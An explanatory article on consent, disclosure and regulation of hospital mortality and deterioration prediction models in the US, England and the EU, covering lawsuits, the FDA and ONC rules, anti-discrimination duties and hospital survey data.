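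The consequences of refusing depend on what a patient refuses. If she withholds her records, the developers have one fewer case and her own care stays the same. If she refuses to be scored, a nurse may not come when her condition worsens. If she declines to hear the score, her doctors can still act on it. Hospitals often don't ask patients about any of these choices, or cover the use of records in a paragraph of the admission papers.

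### Using records to build a model

Matt Dinerstein had two short stays at the University of Chicago's hospital in June 2015. He signed a form allowing the hospital to use and share his medical information for research that its review board had approved and judged to pose minimal risk. The form also included a warning that the research might have commercial value and that he would receive none of it.

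In 2017 the university and Google began a research partnership to predict medical events, including which patients would die in hospital. The university gave Google the records of every adult it had treated from January 2010 to June 2016. It removed direct identifiers such as names but left in the dates of care and the free text of doctors' notes. The University of California, San Francisco, supplied records for the same research without the dates or the notes.

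Dinerstein sued both organizations on behalf of all the patients. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), he argued that Google could work out whose records it had. He used Google apps on his phone, so the company could know when he had been in each hospital building and match those times to the dates in the records. He did not allege that Google had done this, and its agreement with the university prohibited it.

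The district court dismissed the case in September 2020. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2023 but for a different reason, according to Midpage's case summary, *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023). The court held that Dinerstein lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, because he had not plausibly shown that the transfer had harmed him. It found that a broken promise of confidentiality was not enough without further harm, and that the risk of Google one day identifying him was too speculative. The judges also pointed to the form, in which he had expressly agreed to the use of his information for research, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023).

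The ruling therefore settles little about what hospitals ought to ask. It does make similar lawsuits difficult, because patients whose records help build a model can rarely show an injury of their own, even if the model later harms other people. The form is also weak evidence that Dinerstein agreed to this project. He signed it in 2015, but the university and Google did not agree on the transfer until December 2016, and few people being admitted to hospital would leave over a paragraph about research.

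#### Foresight in England

Foresight is a much larger project with a broader aim. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on the records of about 57 million people in England, covering more than 10 billion events such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions between November 2018 and December 2023. Just as a language model predicts the next word, Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. That event could be a hospital admission, a heart attack or a new diagnosis, according to UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, an announcement from a research centre involved in the work.

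The records stayed inside a secure system run by NHS England, which manages England's health service. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided computing power but had no access to the data or the model. Members of the public had helped approve and shape the research.

The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which represent family doctors, objected anyway. They had not known that the project was using data from family doctors, which the NHS had collected for research on COVID-19. Family doctors are legally responsible for those records. The two organizations' joint committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to report itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried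 out a review, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* (June 2025). Kamila Hawthorne, who chairs the college, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope", according to RCGP (2025).

In July 2025 the privacy campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO that NHS England could not show it had followed its own procedures for approving the use of the data. When someone then requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO released only part of it (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

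Foresight's researchers published a preprint in August 2026, but the project does not seem to have restarted. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the team still had not submitted it for approval, and that the investigation's findings did not appear to be public. medConfidential is a determined critic of the project, and its view that the team broke the rules is an accusation, not an official finding.

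The dispute was mainly about purpose. Storing records without names in a secure system protects patients from being identified, but it doesn't show that they or their doctors agreed to this use. People who accepted emergency data collection during a pandemic may not have expected the data to be used to train a general model of the nation's health. Unlike Dinerstein, the doctors could press for a pause without first proving that the project had injured anyone, because they are responsible for the records.

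### Scoring patients without asking them

Penn's review board waived consent for the 2019 trial because the risk was low and because, as Manz and colleagues explain, the trial was evaluating one of the health system's own programmes. If Penn would have introduced the reminders anyway, the trial mainly changed when each clinic got them.

The judgement about risk was also reasonable. The predictions went to clinicians, who decided whether to raise the subject, and an earlier trial had found that training clinicians to use the same conversation guide eased anxiety and depression among people with cancer. Penn's trial reported no adverse events, but this offers limited reassurance because a patient who didn't know about the reminder could hardly have reported that it led to a badly timed conversation.

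A waiver at least means that someone outside the project considered whether to ask patients. Many hospitals skip this step. In *An invisible hand*, an investigation for the health news site STAT, Robbins and Brodwin (2020) found that prominent US hospitals were using predictive tools on patients without their knowledge. One health system in Minnesota had used a model to help plan the discharge of tens of thousands of patients. Oregon Health and Science University (OHSU) monitored most of its adult inpatients for sepsis, and the University of California, Los Angeles, predicted which primary care patients would be hospitalized.

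The hospitals in Oregon and Los Angeles both told STAT that the tools were part of running a hospital, not research. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, replied that no clear line separates the two. She would apply to a review board and either get consent or justify a waiver, which is what Penn did.

Treating research and operations so differently gives hospitals a bad incentive. A hospital that randomizes a model to find out whether it helps has to justify not asking patients for consent. If it turns the same model on for everybody and calls it operations, it may never have to justify that, and it learns less. OHSU had run its sepsis model on 18,000 patients. The model flagged 1,659 of them, and nurses were concerned about 210 of those. The evidence about its effect on deaths and length of stay was inconclusive.

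#### The case for not asking

Doctors have used risk scores for decades without asking patients' permission. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* points out that doctors don't usually discuss automatic readings of electrocardiograms or rule-based risk calculators with patients either, although these affect treatment. Karyn Baum, the doctor who led the rollout of the discharge tool in Minnesota, told STAT that she wouldn't tell a patient that "the X-ray has decided that you're ready to go home." She would rather spend the time on whether the patient has a ride home and can climb the stairs.

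Asking patients for consent can also be impractical with a deterioration model. Kaiser's software scores patients every hour, and some of those who most need the warning are too confused or breathless to discuss the question. A patient who refused would give up a chance of rescue to avoid a calculation that does her no harm by itself.

Refusals could also make a model less accurate. Suppose 1,000 patients look the same in their records, and 200 refuse to let the hospital use theirs to build a model. If 30 of those 200 die, along with 40 of the other 800, the true risk is 7%, but a model built without the 200 would put it at 5%. Refusal rates will probably also differ between groups. If patients from one ethnic group trust the hospital less and refuse more often, the developers will have fewer records from a group that may already be too small to audit, like the 32 Black patients in Stanford's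 comparison.

This argument is about building and testing models. It doesn't justify scoring patients without their knowledge, because a patient can refuse to be scored and still leave her records in the data. It is also a much stronger argument against asking for permission than against giving notice, because telling all patients that the hospital uses a model removes nobody from the records unless the hospital also lets them opt out.

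The orthopaedics department at Parkland Hospital in Dallas had a tool that predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours. STAT reports that clinicians explained the tool to patients and asked them to sign, as required by an agreement covering the tool. STAT gives no figures on how many patients refused or how the request affected them, so the example shows that a hospital can ask patients about a model that predicts imminent death, but not that asking works well.

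#### The case for at least telling patients

Hospitals that don't tell patients about their scores mainly argue that the doctor makes the decision and the score is one of many inputs. The trials described earlier partly support this argument, since doctors often ignored the scores. But the programmes that changed care most did so by making the score harder to ignore. In Tennessee, for example, a patient got a phone call about palliative care unless her oncologist objected within 48 hours.

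Insurance and hospital rules could also steer care, even where doctors are free to disagree with a model. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an insurer that pays only for the treatment a model recommends, or a hospital that makes doctors take a case to a committee of experts before going against the model. A patient offered less treatment under such rules would want to know that a model was involved.

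Patients also need to know that a score is being used before they can challenge it. UK patients' groups could criticize the liver allocation score because NHS Blood and Transplant had published how it worked, and their criticism contributed to a formal review. Nobody outside a hospital can criticize a score that the hospital does not disclose. STAT could not find any patient who had learned afterwards that an undisclosed model had guided their care.

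Patients may also be able to correct the inputs. During the pandemic, Penn's model gave low scores to people without recent blood tests. A patient who knew that the clinic used her test results to decide whom to check on could have told staff that she felt much worse but had avoided the laboratory for fear of infection.

There is some evidence that most people would want to be told when AI is used in their care. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* cites surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor who relied on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified of its use. Only a third trusted health systems to use AI responsibly. The article connects these figures to informed consent law, which requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would consider important in deciding whether to accept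 care.

The questions were about AI in general, and some respondents may have pictured a chatbot in place of a doctor. They might worry less about a regression that prompts a nurse to take their blood pressure, and more about one that predicts their death. People also tend to say yes when asked whether they want more information. The figures are a good reason to notify patients, but they don't show how many would change a decision as a result.

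Hospitals also take a risk when they don't tell patients about these models. Justin Sanders, a palliative care doctor in Boston, told STAT that patients will find out anyway, and that this could undermine trust in work meant to help them. A dying patient who discovers that software prompted her doctor's concern may wonder whether the concern was real. It would probably have seemed unremarkable if the doctor had briefly mentioned the software at the start.

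Permission matters more when patients have less chance to refuse. A reminder to a doctor leads to a conversation that the patient can decline, so a general notice seems enough. The Tennessee patients could also decline, but a nurse who phones about palliative care should be able to explain why she is calling. A patient who needs a rationed treatment can't meaningfully refuse to be scored, because she would lose her place in the queue. She needs an explanation of the rule and a way to appeal, and signing a consent form would add little.

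### Disclosure laws

Several US states now require some disclosure of AI in health care, but most of these rules would not cover a score that only clinicians see. Since January 2025, California has required clinics to label messages about a patient's health that were written by generative AI and to explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read the messages first. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires suppliers to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Neither law would cover Penn's reminders.

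Texas has gone further by requiring practitioners, since September 2025, to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, which include recommendations on a diagnosis or a course of treatment drawn from the patient's record. The requirement isn't limited to generated text, so an alert that suggests transferring a patient to intensive care might well count. A list of people who may benefit from a conversation is harder to call a diagnosis or a treatment.

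A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI systems used in relation to health care or treatment, and its definition of these systems is broad enough to include predictive models. However, providers must tell patients that they are interacting with an AI system, and it is unclear whether a patient is interacting with software that reads their chart overnight. A hospital could comply by adding a line to its admission forms, but its patients would then be only about as well informed as Dinerstein was.

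### Telling patients the score

In the programmes described so far, the predictions went to staff. Stanford divided the work most explicitly, with coaches discussing a patient's goals and the doctor handling the prognosis. Patients could answer differently when asked whether they want to know that a hospital uses a model, whether they want to know their prognosis, and whether they want a number from the model. Evidence on the last question is limited.

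STAT asked four people who had been seriously ill whether they would want to know that software was advising their doctor. Three said no. Stacy Hurt, who had metastatic bowel cancer, compared the information to survival statistics, which she thought would only burden her. Dana Deighton, who was diagnosed with metastatic oesophageal cancer at 43, thought that talk of AI could feel cold when a patient wants warmth. Paul Conway, who has kidney disease, wanted to know and had little sympathy for doctors who feared that "a patient might actually ask questions and you have to answer them."

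Four people can show the range of views but not how common each one is. All four had also survived. Deighton suspected that a model would have given her a dire prediction in 2013, but in 2020 she had shown no sign of the disease for about five years. Someone who outlived a bad prognosis has good reason to be glad that nobody dwelt on it, but a patient who spent her last month on a treatment she would have refused might have answered differently.

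Patients who answered the questionnaire in Penn's second trial were much more eager for information, and most wanted every detail. But they had chosen to fill in a form about their illness, so the sample may be missing patients who prefer not to discuss theirs. Wanting details from a familiar doctor is also different from wanting a percentage from software. A more useful study would ask people with serious illness each of the three questions separately, show them a realistic prediction, and ask a few weeks later whether they were glad to have seen it. It should also include relatives, who often have to decide when the patient no longer can.

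A stronger reason for caution about the raw number is that it is often wrong or easy to misread. Penn's model tended to overestimate the risk of death, and a veteran could easily mistake a CAN score of 90, which is a percentile, for a 90% chance of admission or death. Epic's End of Life Care Index isn't a percentage either. A hospital that wants to share such a score should first convert it into a locally calibrated risk and explain that the estimate describes people with similar records.

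The simplest safeguard is to ask each patient how much she wants to know before telling her anything, and to record the answer where the next doctor will see it. She may want to know whether she is likely to live until summer but not want a percentage, or she may want the doctor to talk to her daughter instead. The doctor can then use the model's estimate to help form a prognosis, and share that prognosis in the way the patient has chosen. If the patient asks where the estimate came from, the doctor should tell her.

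#### Patient councils

Patients can't individually negotiate how a hospital runs its software, but they can advise on it as a group. Stanford's cancer team consulted the hospital's Patient and Family Advisory Council early in the project and called its feedback "particularly invaluable". In its account, the team doesn't say what the council recommended or whether anything changed as a result, so other hospitals can't learn much from it beyond the idea of consulting patients.

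A council could decide what the general notice should contain, whether a coach who phones a patient should mention the model, and which uses of the score need the patient's agreement. It could also read the scripts aloud and say which sentences would frighten someone who had just come home from chemotherapy. It needs to include people who distrust the hospital, or it will mostly hear from patients who would have agreed anyway.

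But a council can't consent for anyone else. On *Dr. AI Will See You Now*, a podcast from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Cynthia Chauhan says she wants patients to be "part of the decision-making" about whether to use AI at all, and a committee includes only a handful of people. Foresight also involved the public, but it still ran into trouble because the doctors responsible for the records did not know how the project was using them.

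## Who is required to check these models

Patients can rarely tell whether a hospital's model works, so they depend on others to check it. In the United States, the state disclosure laws don't require such a check, and no federal rule specifically requires hospitals to test a mortality-prediction model's accuracy on their own patients. Federal regulators review some models before sale, mostly those that warn of immediate danger. The European Union requires an outside assessment of many more models, and further requirements take effect in 2027 and 2028.

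### When the FDA treats a score as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains with examples:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
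- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood test result.
- It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Deterioration models usually fail the conditions for exemption from FDA device regulation. The FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern, and one of its examples of a device is software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. Urgent alerts also fail the last condition, because a clinician in a hurry has little time to question them and is more likely to accept a wrong one. By these standards, Epic's Deterioration Index, which rescores patients every 15 minutes, looks like a device, although it apparently has no FDA clearance.

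Models that predict death months ahead are more likely to avoid FDA review. The agency's closest example is software that estimates the risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant. Doctors use it to plan and to discuss the decision with the patient, and the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software. The FDA would regulate a similar model that used near-real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt an immediate response.

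Epic's End of Life Care Index resembles the transplant example, since nobody has to act on it within minutes. But a long time horizon isn't enough. Doctors must also understand the inputs and accept them for that use, and a clinician must be able to see which inputs mattered for her patient. Stanford's cancer model would have trouble meeting either requirement if a company sold it, because its inputs include odd phrases and its predictions are unexplained.

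#### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease or condition as a device function. The new version is more lenient where only one recommendation makes clinical sense, which is how the transplant model avoids enforcement. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the FDA doesn't explain how it will decide when only one recommendation makes sense.

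The agency also dropped most of the wording that made urgent software automatically fail the third condition, and on January 29 it reissued the guidance to remove a leftover reference. This makes little difference to deterioration models, because urgent software still fails the fourth condition. The law firm Covington also concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not fundamentally deregulated this software. The guidance isn't legally binding, and in practice a vendor decides whether its product is exempt, unless the FDA challenges that decision.

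#### Which deterioration models have clearance

The best-documented clearance is for eCART, the model that outperformed Epic's index at Yale. The FDA cleared it on June 21, 2024, after 267 days, according to the device-clearance database entry *K233253 eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*. The University of Chicago's Polsky Center (2024) reports that its maker, AgileMD, trained it on nearly a million patient encounters at seven hospitals and tested it on almost two million at 21 others. CLEW Medical obtained clearance in 2021 for software that predicts instability in intensive care patients. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced clearance for a sepsis monitor, which Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* describes as the first to run continuously.

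The FDA cleared eCART after finding it "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, a standard that doesn't require proof that patients do better. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 AI devices and found that only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, as Shroff (2026) notes in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*. Clearance can make a model harder to maintain. When the FDA clears a device, it can also approve a plan for future changes, which the company can then make without a new application. eCART's clearance included no such plan, so AgileMD would probably have to apply again if it retrained the model substantially to correct drift.

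The device rules are less clear for models that hospitals build for themselves, such as Kaiser's, because the rules were designed mainly for products that companies sell. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, for a separate law covering models that academic medical centres build and use. He argues against treating these models as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

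### The end of the vendor disclosure rule

Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies record software, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool that came with their certified software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health AI blog, lists many of them, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, and how the developer had validated it and would monitor it. Vendors also had to assess and manage the tool's risks.

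ONC has withdrawn both requirements. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and ending the disclosures, often called model cards. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria but still ends the model cards. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, Congress's auditor. The disclosure requirement will have lasted just under two years.

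ONC's main reason for the change was that clinicians rarely opened the cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the change, and that some said the cards were really for the committees that buy and oversee software. That objection seems right, because a purchasing committee needs to read a card only once for it to be useful. How often doctors open it is therefore a poor measure of its value.

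ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. But the FDA does not regulate many longer-term predictions, probably including most one-year mortality scores. To qualify for this exemption, a vendor is still supposed to give clinicians much of the same information, including a plain description of the data and the validation results, but nobody routinely checks whether it does.

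Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts. A system with 20 hospitals can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff who would know what to ask for.

### What the anti-discrimination rule asks of hospitals

The remaining federal duty falls on hospitals. Under a 2024 rule, any hospital that receives federal health funding must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability when it uses tools that support decisions about patients. It also has a continuing duty to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination, according to an *ACA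 Section 1557 Fact Sheet*. Software for billing or scheduling is exempt if it doesn't affect clinical decisions.

Nearly every mortality-prediction model uses age, so the duty covers almost all of them. But it doesn't specify a fairness audit, a minimum number of patients or an acceptable gap between groups. What counts as reasonable depends partly on a hospital's size and resources, and on what the vendor has told it about possible bias. The end of the model cards may therefore weaken this rule too, because hospitals may no longer be told about that bias.

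A hospital that starts from a model's inputs may also check the wrong groups of patients. The VA's CAN score uses age but not race, yet it seems to underestimate the risk for Black veterans. A hospital with a similar model would have to identify it because it uses age, and might check only whether it treated older patients fairly. The National Early Warning Score uses none of the listed characteristics, but it does use oxygen readings from a fingertip sensor, which can overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to both tools, but a hospital that never compared groups might not know it was violating the ban.

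### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends to predict disease or give a prognosis. If doctors use its output to decide on a diagnosis or treatment, the software belongs at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health, and to III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organization called a notified body must assess software in any of these three classes before it is sold.

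A deterioration model would probably fall into one of the top two classes, because a missed warning can be fatal. A one-year mortality score that prompts planning conversations might be IIa. The same score would very likely be in a higher class if its maker intended doctors to use it to withhold treatment. The EU would therefore require an outside assessment for a score that the FDA might not review.

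Under the EU's AI Act, a medical device that relies on AI and needs a notified body's assessment counts as high-risk. Its maker will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. A hospital that uses it will have to follow the maker's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it, keep its logs and report serious problems.

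These duties have not started. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. They begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients. The rules for devices may still change, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove medical devices from the Act's direct requirements.

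Models already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. A company whose model has drifted might therefore put off rebuilding it, because the new version would have to meet requirements that didn't apply to the old one.

### What hospitals do in practice

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) provides the most detailed national figures for the United States, based on survey answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023.

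| Hospitals' answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Used predictive models | 65% of all hospitals |
| Got models from their record vendor | 79% of users |
| Tested models for accuracy on local data | 61% of users |
| Tested models for bias on local data | 44% of users |

About a quarter of all hospitals were therefore using models without having tested their accuracy locally, and more than a third had not tested for bias. Hospitals with weaker finances, those outside larger health systems and those that built no models themselves were less likely to run these tests. These hospitals depend most on what vendors tell them, which can be risky, as shown by the large gap between Epic's figures for its End of Life Care Index and its buyers' results.

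ONC's analysis of the following year's survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), is more encouraging. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% reported testing it for accuracy, 74% testing it for bias, and 79% checking it after launch. Hospitals are unlikely to have improved that much in one year, so some of the difference probably comes from how the two analyses counted the answers. Small, rural and independent hospitals were still less likely to use predictive AI.

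Both surveys rely on self-reports from hospitals. Stanford's 115-hour fairness audits would count as testing for bias, but an afternoon spent looking at a vendor's dashboard might also count.

### One score, from purchase to its third year

Suppose a US hospital buys a one-year mortality score in January 2027 to prompt planning conversations. The vendor's brochure says that 25% of flagged patients die within a year.

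Before the purchase, the vendor decides that the FDA's exemption applies, and no regulator reviews the decision. The model card requirement has ended, so the hospital asks for the validation results and tests the score on old records, though no federal rule requires this test. The score flags 300 past patients, of whom 66 (22%) died within a year. The 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 27%, so the result is consistent with the brochure.

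At launch, the hospital has to consider whether the score discriminates against patients, because it uses age. The hospital could rely on the vendor's analysis or compare the score's sensitivity and calibration between groups of its own patients. A silent period would be sensible, but the hospital is not required to run one.

In January 2030, the hospital reviews 300 patients it flagged during 2028 and finds that 45 of them (15%) died within a year, with an interval of about 11% to 19%. The brochure's figure is no longer accurate. The duty to prevent discrimination still applies, but no federal rule requires the vendor or the hospital to do this count. If neither does, doctors will keep overestimating the risk to flagged patients.

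| Stage | Required in the United States | Required in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Vendor judges whether the FDA's exemption applies | Notified body assesses the maker's evidence |
| At launch | Hospital makes reasonable efforts against discrimination | Maker supplies instructions for safe use |
| Three years later | Hospital's anti-discrimination duty continues | Maker monitors the device; if the AI Act covers it, the hospital must monitor its use too |

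The European rules might not reveal the problem either. A maker that pools results from 50 hospitals could find good overall accuracy even if the score failed at one of them.

### Lighter or stricter rules?

Supporters of lighter rules can point to cost and delay. The US health department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, though it isn't clear how much of that comes from ending the model cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, broadly welcomed the final rule. The disclosure duty also applied regardless of a tool's level of risk, as Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* explains, so a model predicting missed appointments needed the same kind of card as one predicting death.

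Delaying a model that works can lead to deaths. Kaiser's warning programme seems to have prevented about 460 deaths a year. If Kaiser had needed to wait 267 days for clearance, as AgileMD did, and could not have prepared its staff during that time, about 340 more patients might have died. This estimate assumes that the programme's whole benefit depended on the software, which Kaiser's study could not show. It also leaves out any harmful models that a review would have stopped.

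A better argument against relying on central approval is that a model's accuracy can vary widely between hospitals, as the Deterioration Index's did. Even if a national review is honest, a particular hospital can't use it to predict how accurate the model will be there.

But that is also an argument for requiring local tests, which many hospitals don't seem to run voluntarily. Competition alone may not solve the problem, because hospitals can't easily choose the better product if vendors don't have to publish comparable figures.

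Outside checks can also find faults that vendors have little reason to publicize. Nonalgorithmic contrasts HTI-5 with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors for problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, raising the share to 84%. Human review was part of the design, so the reversals partly show that the safeguard worked. But the public learned of them only because a campaign group sued for the records.

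A narrower rule could meet some of the objections on both sides. Regulators could require each hospital to compare predictions with its own patients' outcomes every year, but only for models that affect serious decisions. They could also have medical record vendors build the calculation into their software. Most hospitals that use predictive models get them from those vendors, so small hospitals would not each need a team of data scientists. They would still need reliable records of who had died, and someone with the authority to switch off a failing model.
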